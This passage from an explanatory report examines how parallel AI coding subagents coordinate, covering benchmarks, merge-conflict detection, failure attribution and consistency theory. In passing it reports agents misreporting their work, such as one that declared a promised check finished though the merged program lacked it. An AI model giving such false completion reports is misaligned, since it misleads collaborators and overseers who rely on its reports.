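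Khatua and colleagues say that one message stating the right default would have prevented this. Their account suggests that the agents also failed to compare the two values, although both had been stated. The first agent had mentioned that the option should be off, like the one in a similar function.

The instructions may also have led agents to discuss location more than design. Agents were told to prevent all merge conflicts, name exact files and line numbers, and coordinate "line-by-line". They were also told to share their approach, but the instructions included much less about agreeing on behaviour.

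Early planning was the best predictor of a clean merge. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% of other runs. The pattern held in seven of eight difficulty groups. Runs without conflicts averaged 32.6 references to specific lines, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. These are correlations, since the researchers did not assign some agents to plan early. They also concern only merge conflicts, and avoiding those is only part of success.

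### Why pairs that had talked still failed

Khatua and colleagues read the traces of 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In one of these runs, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said where its code would go, but A then wrote its part as though B's code would not be there.

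Another 32% involved commitments that an agent did not keep. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged program did not contain it. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the other agent's branch.

The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question about which approach to use unanswered. More messages might have helped in those cases. In the largest group, the recipient already had the information but did not act on it.

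### Results with newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, but in May 2026 CooperBench's developers (2026) published scores for GPT-5.5 running in Codex. They gave pairs of agents a shared Git repository, so that the agents could fetch each other's code as well as talk. They also tested a team with a shared task list and scratchpad, in which one agent leads, implements one feature and integrates the other agent's work.

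*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as faulty after an audit. In one case, the description calls a parameter `compress` while the hidden tests call it `compression`. The audit also lists two features for the image library Pillow whose descriptions contradict each other. One requires a read-only state to survive saving to a different file, while the other requires the new file to be writable by default. People can evidently miss contradictory subgoals even after writing and testing a joint solution.

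The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and tasks | One agent | Two peers | Lead and member |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all tasks | 48 | 28 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all tasks | 47 | 26 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 56 | 51 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5, without the 183 excluded tasks | 66 | 59 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55 | 28 | Not tested |

Du and colleagues did the audit while running their own system on the benchmark, which is a reason for caution. But they applied the same exclusions to every system, and the three GPT-5.5 set-ups rank in the same order with or without the exclusions.

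The gap between one agent and two peers is much smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5. Better models and the shared repository may each explain part of this. The repository also created a new kind of failure, in which both agents submitted identical code. This happened in 32% of the GPT-5.5 pairs, and CooperBench's developers describe how two agents can pull each other's changes until only one feature is left. The lead helped more by integrating the agents' changes than by preventing conflicts. In the full version of the team, the two agents' changes conflicted in 79% of the pairs, and the lead resolved most of these conflicts afterwards. Written records also helped. In a test on about 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad cut the number solved from 31 to 15.

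Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the messages lack. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, they tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a newer benchmark of 85 pairs of requirements. In 50 pairs, which they call contradictory, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, although a joint solution always exists. In the other 35, which they call complementary, the two parts have to agree on an interface. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final program met both requirements.

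| Set-up | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62 | 86 |
| Orchestrator with a subagent for each requirement | 58 | 77 |
| Two agents in turn | 54 | 77 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| In parallel, told that the other exists | 26 | 60 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20 | 63 |
| In parallel, with messages as fixed checkpoints | 22 | 71 |
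| In parallel, with messages and the other's full requirement | 56 | 83 |

Each pair accounts for two or three percentage points, so small differences mean little. But seeing the other agent's full requirement raised success on the contradictory pairs from 20% to 56%, far more than messaging alone did. Six combinations of coding agents and open-weight models showed the same pattern, averaging 24% with messages alone and 48% when agents also had both requirements.

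This is encouraging for subagents because their orchestrator already has all the subgoals and can put the relevant ones in every brief. With Opus 4.8, Mediratta and colleagues' orchestrator, which delegated all the coding, did almost as well as the single agent. It fell further behind with the open-weight models, at 46% against the single agent's 60% on the contradictory pairs.

The Opus 4.8 agents addressed the contested code in 88% of conversations about contradictory pairs, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement about names, interfaces or who would edit what. Timing was a bigger problem than what they discussed, because agents had to check for messages themselves and mostly did so at the beginning and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

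Agreement did not guarantee success either. Some pairs of agents agreed on a sound joint design, but then each left the merge to the other, or both avoided the contested code. Naming an owner for that code helped. When agents knew both requirements and the requirements contradicted each other, 85% of conversations assigned the contested code to one agent. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of conversations, though, one agent took over both requirements and the other withdrew, which removed the conflict but gave up the parallel work.

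Other findings from 2026 also suggest that a communication channel achieves little by itself. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) tested Claude Code's agent teams, whose members can message each other. The teams were the fastest and cheapest of four set-ups but had the lowest pass rate, 16.3%, below that of a single agent working in sequence. In Cho and Lee's study, agents given only a shared workspace ended up with the same text without sharing the same intentions. Cho and Lee attribute the gains in their workspace to agents claiming files, announcing progress and checking the state of the project.

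### Avoiding shared code

Agents can also reduce conflict by keeping away from each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents in a swarm all had the same task, unlike other agents in the study, to which Anthropic gave contradictory instructions. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

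Anthropic measured how many pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, the agents merged into the main program. It also measured code sharing, roughly the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote. In swarms of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial sharing.

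A high merge rate therefore isn't evidence that agents have learned to resolve conflicts, since they may have arranged their work so that no merge conflicts arise. The games were also poor whichever model built them, so the experiment does not show that Sonnet 5's way of working produced better games.

Subagents might also collide without noticing because agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the study's experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The two subagents in the clog-cli run may have chosen the folder `/tmp/t1` for the same reason. This similarity could also prevent some conflicts, because subagents that fill a gap in their briefs with the same default will agree without messaging each other. It doesn't help when their different tasks lead them to different choices, as in the shop.

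### Facts that only one agent knows

In the shop, only subagent A knows that it has stored one price per product. Psychologists study a similar problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can reach the right decision only if its members share facts that only they know. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which had to choose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

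Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models were correct in 17–36%, worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence once they had it. Anthropic compares this with research in which people either don't share what only they know or don't insist on it once a consensus has formed.

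Mythos 5's score suggests that more capable models will share such facts more reliably. But these groups knew which decision they were discussing, whereas subagents with separate briefs have no common question to prompt them to share what they know.

### What a message must contain

A message can reveal a conflict only if it includes something the recipient can compare with its own work. If A wrote "I'm editing the checkout file", B would conclude that their work doesn't conflict. It would be more useful for A to write "I'm storing one price per product, so the checkout will be wrong if two customers can pay different prices". This gives A's design choice and the condition it relies on, so B could see that its discounts break that condition. The message also has to arrive before B has built on the opposite assumption, and it should specify who will change which design.

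*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that a vague warning helped a working agent about as much as no warning at all. Knowing what another agent has changed, but not why, can do harm. When Mediratta and colleagues ran agents in turn and showed the later one its predecessor's edit history, the share of handovers in which it overwrote earlier work rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents judged the earlier edits against their own requirement and took them for mistakes. STORM's comments are one way to supply the reason for a change, because they state the purpose of each block of code.

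A promise or a report of completion raises a separate difficulty, because the recipient needs to know whether it is true. How much a message should change the recipient's mind depends on how often the sender would have sent it anyway:

odds(done | message) = odds(done) × P(message | done) / P(message | not done)

As an invented example, suppose an agent makes a promised change 80% of the time. It reports success 95% of the time when it has made the change and 75% of the time when it hasn't. A report of success then raises the probability that the change exists only from 80% to about 84%. If the agent instead supplies a test that passes 95% of the time when the change exists and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a pass raises the probability to about 99%. The instructions in CooperBench required every agent to send a final summary of what it had implemented, so receiving a summary was little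 evidence that the work was there.

A commitment is checkable if someone other than the sender can find out whether it was kept. Khatua and colleagues suggest pasting the exact first line of a function into the message, agreeing precisely where new code will go, and running integration checks before anyone declares the work safe. In the Jinja task, a pasted line would have shown the wrong default, though someone would still have needed to compare it with the right one.

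A program can do that comparison instead. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form messages with recorded findings and interface contracts. Before an agent writes a module, it records in a contract the names, arguments and results that other agents may rely on. Software generates placeholder code from the contract so that the others can start work, and later rejects the finished module if it doesn't match the contract. If an agent revises a contract, agents that depend on it cannot finish until they have read the new version.

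Across five models and three benchmarks, teams using this protocol scored 28% higher than teams that exchanged free-form messages, and 11% higher than single agents. Xue and colleagues changed several things at once, including how agents share findings, so the contracts may account for only part of the gain. With Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, the software found at least one contract breach in 54% of tasks. Li and colleagues' annotators identified only five missing interface contracts in 1,062 runs. Mismatches between separately written parts therefore look much more common when a program checks for them, although the two figures measure different things and agents might have fixed many of the breaches anyway.

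*GenCoord* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act in a simulated physical world. Each agent states in a fixed notation what it will do and what it needs from its partner. The system creates a commitment only if the two statements are compatible, then checks the action record to see whether both agents carried it out. There is also some evidence that agents do better when software enforces a rule than when the rule is only written down. Du and colleagues gave new agents the same working rules either as text or with software that enforced them. The agents passed 34.6% of test cases with the text and 41.2% with enforcement, though the uncertainty is large.

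In the shop, a contract for the pricing function could help if A was still working when B added the customer to the function's arguments. A would have to read the revised contract before finishing, and might then realise that its stored prices were wrong. If A didn't notice, the software would still accept its module, because the software compares names, arguments and types without running the code, and a stored price has the same type whichever customer it belongs to.

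## Testing the combined result and tracing a failure back

Software that compares only names and types can't find the shop's conflict, so someone has to run the combined program. When an orchestrator merges its subagents' work, it can check whether the edits overlap, whether the program builds and whether its tests pass. Each check finds conflicts that the previous one misses, and some conflicts get past all three.

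### What each check catches

Version control normally merges two changed versions of a program by comparing them with the base, the last version they had in common. It accepts a change if only one side changed that passage, and reports a textual conflict if both did or if one side deleted a file that the other edited. This is quick. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, measured a median of 0.02 seconds per merge. But the comparison ignores what the code does, so it accepts incompatible changes if they are in different places. It also rejects some compatible changes, which *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) calls false conflicts. For example, it reports a conflict when two subagents each add a different item at the end of the same list, even though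 the merged list could contain both.

Building the program can reveal parts that don't fit together. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) gives the example of one agent adding a required argument to a function while another writes a new call in the old form. In a language such as Java, the compiler rejects the call, but a Python program fails only when it reaches that line, so the mistake may get through to the tests. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) records a similar mismatch in a run with GPT-6.1 Sol. One subagent called another's module with an argument that the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed the mismatch.

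Tests also catch changes in behaviour, as in the CooperBench runs that merged cleanly and then failed, but only in situations that somebody thought to include. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a conflict much like the shop's. One agent stores copies of prices for reuse and makes the existing update function clear the stored copy when a price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. The text merges cleanly, but after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100. The first agent had no bulk updates to test and the second had no stored prices, so both agents' tests would pass on the merged program.

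### Merging in the background

Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, proposed running these checks while people are still working. Their tool, Crystal, merges copies of two developers' committed changes in the background, builds the result and runs its tests. If something fails, it alerts the developers while they still remember what they assumed. Crystal reports only conflicts that occur when it merges, builds or tests the code, whereas other tools of the time raised false alarms by warning people whenever they worked on related code.

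Brun and colleagues replayed the history of nine open-source projects to find out how common such conflicts were. Of 3,562 merges, 564 (16%) had a textual conflict. Three of the projects had substantial test suites that the researchers could run.

| Project | Merges | Textual conflict | Build failure | Test failure | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 17% | 0.1% | 4% | 79% |
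| Perl 5 | 185 | 8% | 4% | 28% | 61% |
| Voldemort | 147 | 17% | 10% | 3% | 69% |
| All three | 1,694 | 16% | 1% | 6% | 76% |

Version control missed 133 of the 399 conflicts, or a third. These 133 make up about 9% of the merges that had no textual conflicts. The paper's prose says 33% of clean merges, but its own counts contradict this. Test conflicts include any merged program that fails its tests, so the figures may include failures that existed on one side before the merge.

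*Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) revised the average duration of textual conflicts from the 2011 analysis's 9.8 days to 3.2 days, with a median of 0.7 days. By default, Crystal checks for new commits every ten minutes, which is frequent for people but not for subagents. In the seqtk run, it would have checked about twice between the launch of the subagents and the deadline, and it would have had nothing to merge if they committed their work only at the end.

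Some orchestrators already check more often. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* describes one that compared its program with a reference program every one to five minutes. In one set-up, the orchestrator re-checked nearly every change to shared code, but mostly with stored inputs. Rerunning stored inputs is a good way to check whether a change broke something that used to work, but it can miss a new interaction between two changes.

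### How often AI-written changes conflict

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 AI-written pull requests into their target branches and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. The rate ranged from 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for Codex. It also rose with the size of the change, from about 10% at around two lines to nearly 30% at around 25. The sample excluded pull requests that the projects had accepted, so the rate for all AI-written changes is probably lower. Many of the conflicts may have been with changes that people made.

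Pairs of AI-written pull requests that are open at the same time are closer to the work of parallel subagents. Xu and colleagues merged one such pair from each of several hundred projects. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same product, such as Codex, and 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products. In a follow-up by the same three researchers, Subramanian and colleagues compared both kinds of pair within 60 projects and found rates of 28% and 43%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. Subagents usually run in the same product, so the same-product figures are more relevant to them.

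In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests had not changed any of the same files. Subramanian and colleagues explain that pull requests often start from different versions of a project, so merging two of them also brings in older changes that only one branch contains. They managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 merged cleanly. An orchestrator can avoid most such conflicts by starting all subagents from the same version.

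These studies measured only textual conflicts, and much less evidence exists about conflicts in behaviour. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), agents edited shared code that merged automatically. A manual check of 60 runs found conflicts in meaning in roughly 5–10%, but the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which are inconsistent with that overall rate.

Xia and colleagues used 417 pairs of related changes from the history of the web framework Django. An agent carried out each change separately, and the researchers then merged the two patches. Only one of 834 runs showed interference. But when they deliberately changed one of Django's helper functions while GPT-5.5 was writing code that used it, the merged program failed in 105 of 108 runs. They suggest that the historical changes rarely clashed because developers had already made them compatible during development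 and review.

The way they counted conflicts may also have lowered the first figure. At first, they ran only a patch's own tests on that patch but both sets of tests on the merged program. If patch B broke one of A's tests by itself, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict. They corrected this by running all the tests on every version and counting

|F_merged \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

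where each F is the set of tests that fail on that version, and \ means "except those in". The formula counts only tests that pass with each patch alone and fail when the two are together. But a test for a feature that only A adds will normally fail with B alone, so the formula ignores it even if the merge has broken the feature. This would exclude the researchers' own price example, because the test that exposes the old price needs the bulk-update function, which the other patch doesn't have. The shop's conflict would not count either.

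### Generated tests

Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, use a comparison that can count such a loss. They start from a definition by Horwitz and colleagues, under which two changes conflict if the merged program can't satisfy the specifications of both. Developers seldom write such specifications down, so the researchers' tool, SAM, generates tests to stand in for them. Each test describes what the program should do with one particular input. SAM works on Java programs:

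1. It merges the two versions as text and stops if there is a textual conflict.
2. It looks for methods, constructors or fields that both sides changed, and stops if there are none.
3. It builds the original program, A's version, B's version and the merged version.
4. It uses test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop to write tests based on A's version and on B's.
5. It runs every test on all four versions.
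6. It compares the results and reports any test that suggests a conflict.

Let O, A, B and M be a test's results on the original, A's version, B's version and the merged version. SAM reports a conflict if

(A ≠ O and M = O) or (B ≠ O and M = O) or (O = A = B = pass and M = fail)

In the first two cases, the merge undoes a behaviour change that one side made, and in the last it breaks a behaviour that both sides preserved.

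Da Silva and colleagues illustrate the last case with a method that tidies up text and accidentally makes two calls to remove extra spaces. Two developers each delete a different call, so the merged method doesn't remove extra spaces at all. The table shows this test and three for the shop, where a lamp costs £50 and a code takes off 20%.

| Test | Original | A alone | B alone | Merged | Conflict? |
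|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied text has no double spaces | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| The first shopper, without a code, pays £50 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| The first shopper, with a code, pays £40 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| A shopper with a code pays £40 after one without a code has looked at the lamp | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Yes |

Only the last shop test reveals the conflict, and it also has to run on versions without discount codes. If it calls the old pricing function with a customer as an extra argument, it stops with an error, which SAM ignores because errors could cause false alarms. A test that goes through the checkout and enters a code that the old program ignores would fail rather than stop with an error.

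However, SAM would stop at step 2 and never run these tests, because subagent A changed the checkout and subagent B changed the pricing function. Taken literally, that step would also skip the text-tidying example, because the two deleted calls are in different methods. An orchestrator could leave the step out, but it would then have to generate tests for much more of the program.

Da Silva and colleagues tried SAM on 85 pairs of changes from open-source projects, 28 of which interfered with each other. The best combination of generators found nine of the 28, with few false alarms. The generators often failed to create the complex objects needed to trigger a conflict, or failed to check the value it affected.

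Language models might write more relevant tests. Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, added Code Llama 70B to the method and tested it on a set with 29 conflicts. Across eight settings, the model's tests found five conflicts, including one that none of the other generators had found, and raised no false alarms. But generating the tests took more than 130 hours, whereas one version of EvoSuite found six conflicts in about two hours. On average, only 5–12% of the model's tests compiled, depending on the setting. Code Llama is far weaker than today's coding models, so these figures are a poor guide to what an orchestrator could achieve now, although a better model would still have to write a test with two shoppers in turn.

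The conflict that only Code Llama found involved a list to which both developers had added items. One version had 23 items and the other had 21, and the test expected 23. If the merged list contains both sets of additions, it will fail this test even though it may be what both developers wanted. Da Silva and colleagues accept that tests can detect interference but can't determine whether it is unwanted, which depends on what the developers intended.

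### AI review of a merge

An AI reviewer can try to work out those intentions, but it may have little evidence if it sees only the merged program. In the shop, it would find one stored price per product and a function that can return a different price for each customer. A careful reviewer might notice the problem, but to fix it, the reviewer would also have to work out whether all customers are meant to pay the same price.

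In the text-tidying example, the merged code is short and consistent, and doesn't show that the method ever removed extra spaces. A reviewer that compared this code with the original would see that both calls were gone. The reviewer would also need to see the two separate changes to realise that neither developer wanted this, since each had left one call in place.

An orchestrator can give a reviewer the original program, each subagent's changes and all the briefs. This may not be enough, because subagent A's brief covers only speed. Cognition's reviewer can find bugs in a single set of changes without seeing how Devin wrote the code, but a reviewer of a merge has to know what each subagent was relying on.

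The available studies do not measure how often AI reviewers find behavioural conflicts in merged code. Studies of textual conflicts suggest that reconstructing intentions is difficult. *Merge-Bench* (2026) tested how well models resolve textual conflicts and allowed them to leave a conflict unresolved if the intention was unclear. Every model tested gave more than one wrong resolution for every two right ones. A wrong resolution is worse for a programmer than an unresolved conflict, and if it does twice as much harm as a right one does good, every model did more harm than good overall. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3 Pro, which are well behind the current best.

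Choosing between the two versions is often not enough either. Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting passages with what the projects eventually used. A reviewer that always picked the best option from one side, the other side or both together would have matched the final version in only 76% of cases.

A reviewer can also start from the output of other tools. *CodeCRDT*'s evaluator agent uses messages from the TypeScript compiler, which reveal duplicate declarations, mismatched types and broken references but not a wrong price. A failing test can reveal a wrong price, but it doesn't identify which changes caused it. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025) notes that tools that automatically merge, build and test code report errors without pinpointing the conflict that caused them.

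### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Failure attribution means searching a failed run's trace for the agent and step that caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which human experts identified the responsible agent and step. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 from automatically generated systems. Most of the tasks are general, such as finding information on the web.

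Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, set out the benchmark's definition of a cause. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the root cause is the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which correcting agent i's action at step t leads to success

The CHIEF method turns the trace into a graph of causes. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. CHIEF then links subtasks, agents and steps by their dependencies. The model also describes what a good result for each subtask would have looked like. CHIEF works backwards from the end of the run, looking for subtasks that fell short, then for the agents and steps responsible. Finally, it rules out steps that only passed on an earlier error and errors that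 an agent later corrected.

Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with several other methods. FAMAS replays a task many times and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure. GraphTracer is a model trained specifically for failure attribution. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right agent and the right step. In every row except the last, the methods had access to the correct answer to the original task.

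| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| One prompt with the whole trace | 50 | 5 | 61 | 13 |
| FAMAS | 62 | 41 | 56 | 24 |
| GraphTracer | 75 | 29 | 77 | 50 |
| CHIEF | 78 | 29 | 77 | 52 |
| CHIEF without the correct answer | 72 | 29 | 69 | 46 |

CHIEF usually identifies the agent responsible for a failure, but on Magentic-One's longer traces it finds the right step in fewer than a third of runs. FAMAS finds the step more often on those traces but uses almost eight times as many tokens. An orchestrator that relied on CHIEF would often send the problem to the right subagent but give it an incorrect explanation of what failed.

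Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, look for several errors in the same trace. Their method uses a graph in which an arrow from error type X to type Y means that X tends to lead to Y. They build it from traces in which the errors are already labelled. One measure is how often X comes first when both occur, and another is how much more common Y is when X is present:

w = √(P(X first | both occur) × [P(Y | X) − P(Y | no X)])

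Suppose X comes first in 75% of traces that contain both, and Y occurs in 60% of traces with X and 20% of those without it. Then w = √(0.75 × (0.6 − 0.2)), or about 0.55. For some arrows, Hou and colleagues also have a language model rewrite the step that contains X and continue the run with the same tool results. If Y then disappears often enough, they treat the link as causal.

To analyse a new trace, a model first lists the errors it can find. EDGE then prompts it to look again for errors that the listed ones tend to cause. Hou and colleagues tested this on TRAIL, a benchmark that labels the type and location of each error. They measured F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 for error types rose from 34 to 42 on general questions and from 27 to 39 on programming tasks. Scores for getting both the type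 and the location right were much lower, at 15% on general questions and 2% on programming tasks.

EDGE also helped most models find more errors in MAST's traces, though with more false alarms. Hou and colleagues built the graph for these tests from the same traces they used for evaluation. When they instead built it from 80% of the traces and tested two models on the rest, F1 still improved in all four comparisons, by 2 to 12 points.

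### When two correct pieces of work cause one failure

A method that names a single culprit can't properly represent the shop's conflict. The shop would work if either subagent A had stored only the ordinary price or subagent B had applied the discount outside the pricing function. Both design choices are decisive errors under the benchmark's definition, although each subagent followed its brief. The earlier error counts as the root cause, so a small difference in timing could shift the blame from one subagent to the other. Wang and colleagues' definition also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, which isn't true of parallel subagents.

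The orchestrator's briefs came before both choices, so a method could trace the failure to the orchestrator instead. That would help improve the next briefs, but it would not show which two designs clash in the current program.

Sometimes correcting one subagent's work is not enough to prevent the failure. Suppose three features each need 5 gigabytes of memory on a server that has 8. Removing any one of them still leaves a need for 10. The method will find no step whose correction leads to success unless it also covers the orchestrator's plan.

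Even an ordinary handover can leave responsibility for a failure unclear. In one trace discussed by Wang and colleagues, the orchestrator noted that a place had to be within a five-minute walk, but the web-search agent overlooked this. The orchestrator may not have passed the limit on clearly, or the search agent may have ignored it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF looks for one decisive cause and that they haven't tested it on failures that build up from several small deviations.

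Attributing a failure to several errors helps because the result can include both A's choice and B's. But EDGE's arrows connect types of error. Neither choice is an error by itself, and MAST has no type for the clash between them. EDGE's graph also combines many traces, so two arrows pointing to the same failure could mean that either error is enough to cause it or that both are needed.

With two subagents, the orchestrator can tell whether a failure comes from one change or from the combination by comparing four versions of the program: the original, A's change alone, B's change alone, and both together. The merged shop charges the wrong price. Without A's change, the discounts work, and without B's, every shopper correctly pays £50. The failure therefore comes from the combination, and the orchestrator should show it to both subagents or choose which design to change. This comparison requires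 keeping the original program and each subagent's changes separately. Xia and colleagues recommend preserving the same records in future studies of parallel work. In a shared workspace, it may be impossible to remove one subagent's edits cleanly once another has built on them.

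## Why checks on pairs of subagents can miss a conflict

The effects of two subagents' changes can be separated by comparing four versions of a program, with neither change, each change alone, and both. With 20 subagents there would be 2²⁰ versions, more than a million, so an orchestrator might test only the 190 pairs. But some conflicts appear only when three or more subagents' changes are combined, and tests on pairs would miss them. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) works out when checks on pairs are enough. Several of its theorems come from database research of the early 1980s, but its experiments with AI agents are new.

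### Three agreements that cannot all hold

Suppose three agents each have to choose yes or no. Call their choices A, B and C, and suppose each pair of agents has an agreement:

A = B, B = C, A ≠ C

The agents can meet any two of these. They can't meet all three, because the first two make A equal to C.

In a shop, A might record whether checkout prices include tax, B whether receipt prices include it, and C whether the accounts include it. Receipts have to match the checkout, and the accounts copy the receipts, but the accountant wants the accounts to treat tax differently from the checkout. Someone who reviews any one of these requirements will find that it can be met, but all three can't be met together.

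A check on pairs detects the problem if the agents compare values they have already chosen, because at least one agreement fails and they can see which. If they compare what each could still accept, every check passes, because each agreement by itself leaves both yes and no open. Heng points out that agents usually exchange this second kind of information, such as plans, ranges and constraints. An orchestrator that checks plans before work starts is therefore more likely to miss such a conflict than one that compares finished results.

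### When the overlaps form a tree

The same puzzle arises in databases. Think of a table as a list of allowed combinations. Two tables are consistent if they contain the same entries in the columns they share. A whole set of tables is globally consistent if one large table with all the columns could have produced every one of them. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency*, give this example:

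| Columns | Allowed combinations |
|---|---|
| A and B | 00, 11 |
| B and C | 01, 10 |
| A and C | 00, 11 |

Every column contains both 0 and 1 in each table where it appears, so each pair of tables is consistent. But A has to equal B, B has to differ from C, and A has to equal C. No values meet all three conditions, so no single table can combine the smaller ones.

In *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983), Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved that pairwise consistency guarantees global consistency if and only if the tables can be arranged in a tree so that the tables containing any given column form a connected part of it. Tables with the columns AB, BC and CD pass this test because they form a chain. Tables with AB, BC and AC fail it because, whichever table goes in the middle, the other two share a column that it lacks.

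Checks on pairs are enough in a tree because the large table can be built by adding one small table at a time. For example, BC is added to AB and shares only B with it. CD then shares only C with the result, and C is already in BC, so the check between BC and CD covers it. In the triangle, the last table shares A with one earlier table and C with the other, and no check on pairs covers A and C together.

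The database researchers apparently didn't know that Nikolai Vorob'ev had found an equivalent condition for probability distributions in 1962. A program can test for the condition quickly with a method that *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) credits to Graham and, independently, to Yu and Ozsoyoglu. The method repeatedly deletes any column that appears in only one table and any table whose columns all appear in another. If this deletes everything, checks on pairs are enough. The method can't delete anything from the triangle, because every column appears in two tables and no table's columns all appear in another.

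For subagents, the columns are decisions that several of them share. A planner, a coder and a tester that pass work down a line form a tree, whereas three subagents that each share an interface with the other two form a cycle. Checks on pairs can't rule out a conflict in a cycle, though there may not be one. In *Properties of acyclic database schemes* (1981), Beeri, Fagin and colleagues suggested that tree-like schemes could describe almost any real-world data. Orchestrators may not usually divide work in a tree-like way, and Heng's studies don't measure whether they do.

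### An orchestrator that holds every shared field

An orchestrator can turn a cycle into a tree by keeping all the shared fields in its own record. Each subagent then compares its work only with that record, so the overlaps form a star. In the three-agent example, the orchestrator would have to record A, B and C together. No combination of the three satisfies every agreement, so at least one subagent will find that the record violates its agreement.

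Heng uses this to explain why teams with a central coordinator often work. The seqtk run had this structure, because every brief described the same interface. But an orchestrator that receives only summaries, as can happen in Claude Code's scripted workflows, doesn't hold the shared fields and is in much the same position as another subagent. The orchestrator also has to know which fields are shared.

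Recording one chosen value per field is cheap. Keeping track of every combination that is still possible can be expensive, because the work grows roughly as

n × d^(w+1)

where n is the number of decisions, d the number of options for each, and w a measure of how entangled they are. A chain of 100 yes-or-no decisions has w = 1 and needs about 400 steps. If 20 such decisions all depend on one another, w is 19 and the figure is about 21 million. A hundred subagents in a line can therefore be easier to check than 20 that all affect each other.

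### No group size is always enough

Checking groups of three would catch the conflict in the first example but miss one in a larger ring. Suppose 20 agents form a circle and each must match the next, except for one neighbouring pair that must differ. Any 19 of these 20 requirements can be met together, but all 20 can't. In the same way, a check on groups of k requirements misses the conflict in a ring of more than k agents, so no fixed group size is always enough.

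A program that checks the whole ring can still find the contradiction easily. It only has to count the agreements that require a difference. If the count is odd, the agreements in the ring can't all hold. A logic solver would also find the contradiction if it received all the agreements at once.

For some kinds of constraint, checking small groups of subagents is enough to rule out a conflict. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, applies to convex sets, which are regions without dents or holes. In d-dimensional space, if every d + 1 of these sets share a point, then all of them do. Suppose ten subagents each accept a range of values for one timeout setting. If every two ranges overlap, at least one value suits all ten. If each subagent instead accepts a convex region of values for two settings, the orchestrator would have to check groups of three.

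### Conversions that fail around a loop

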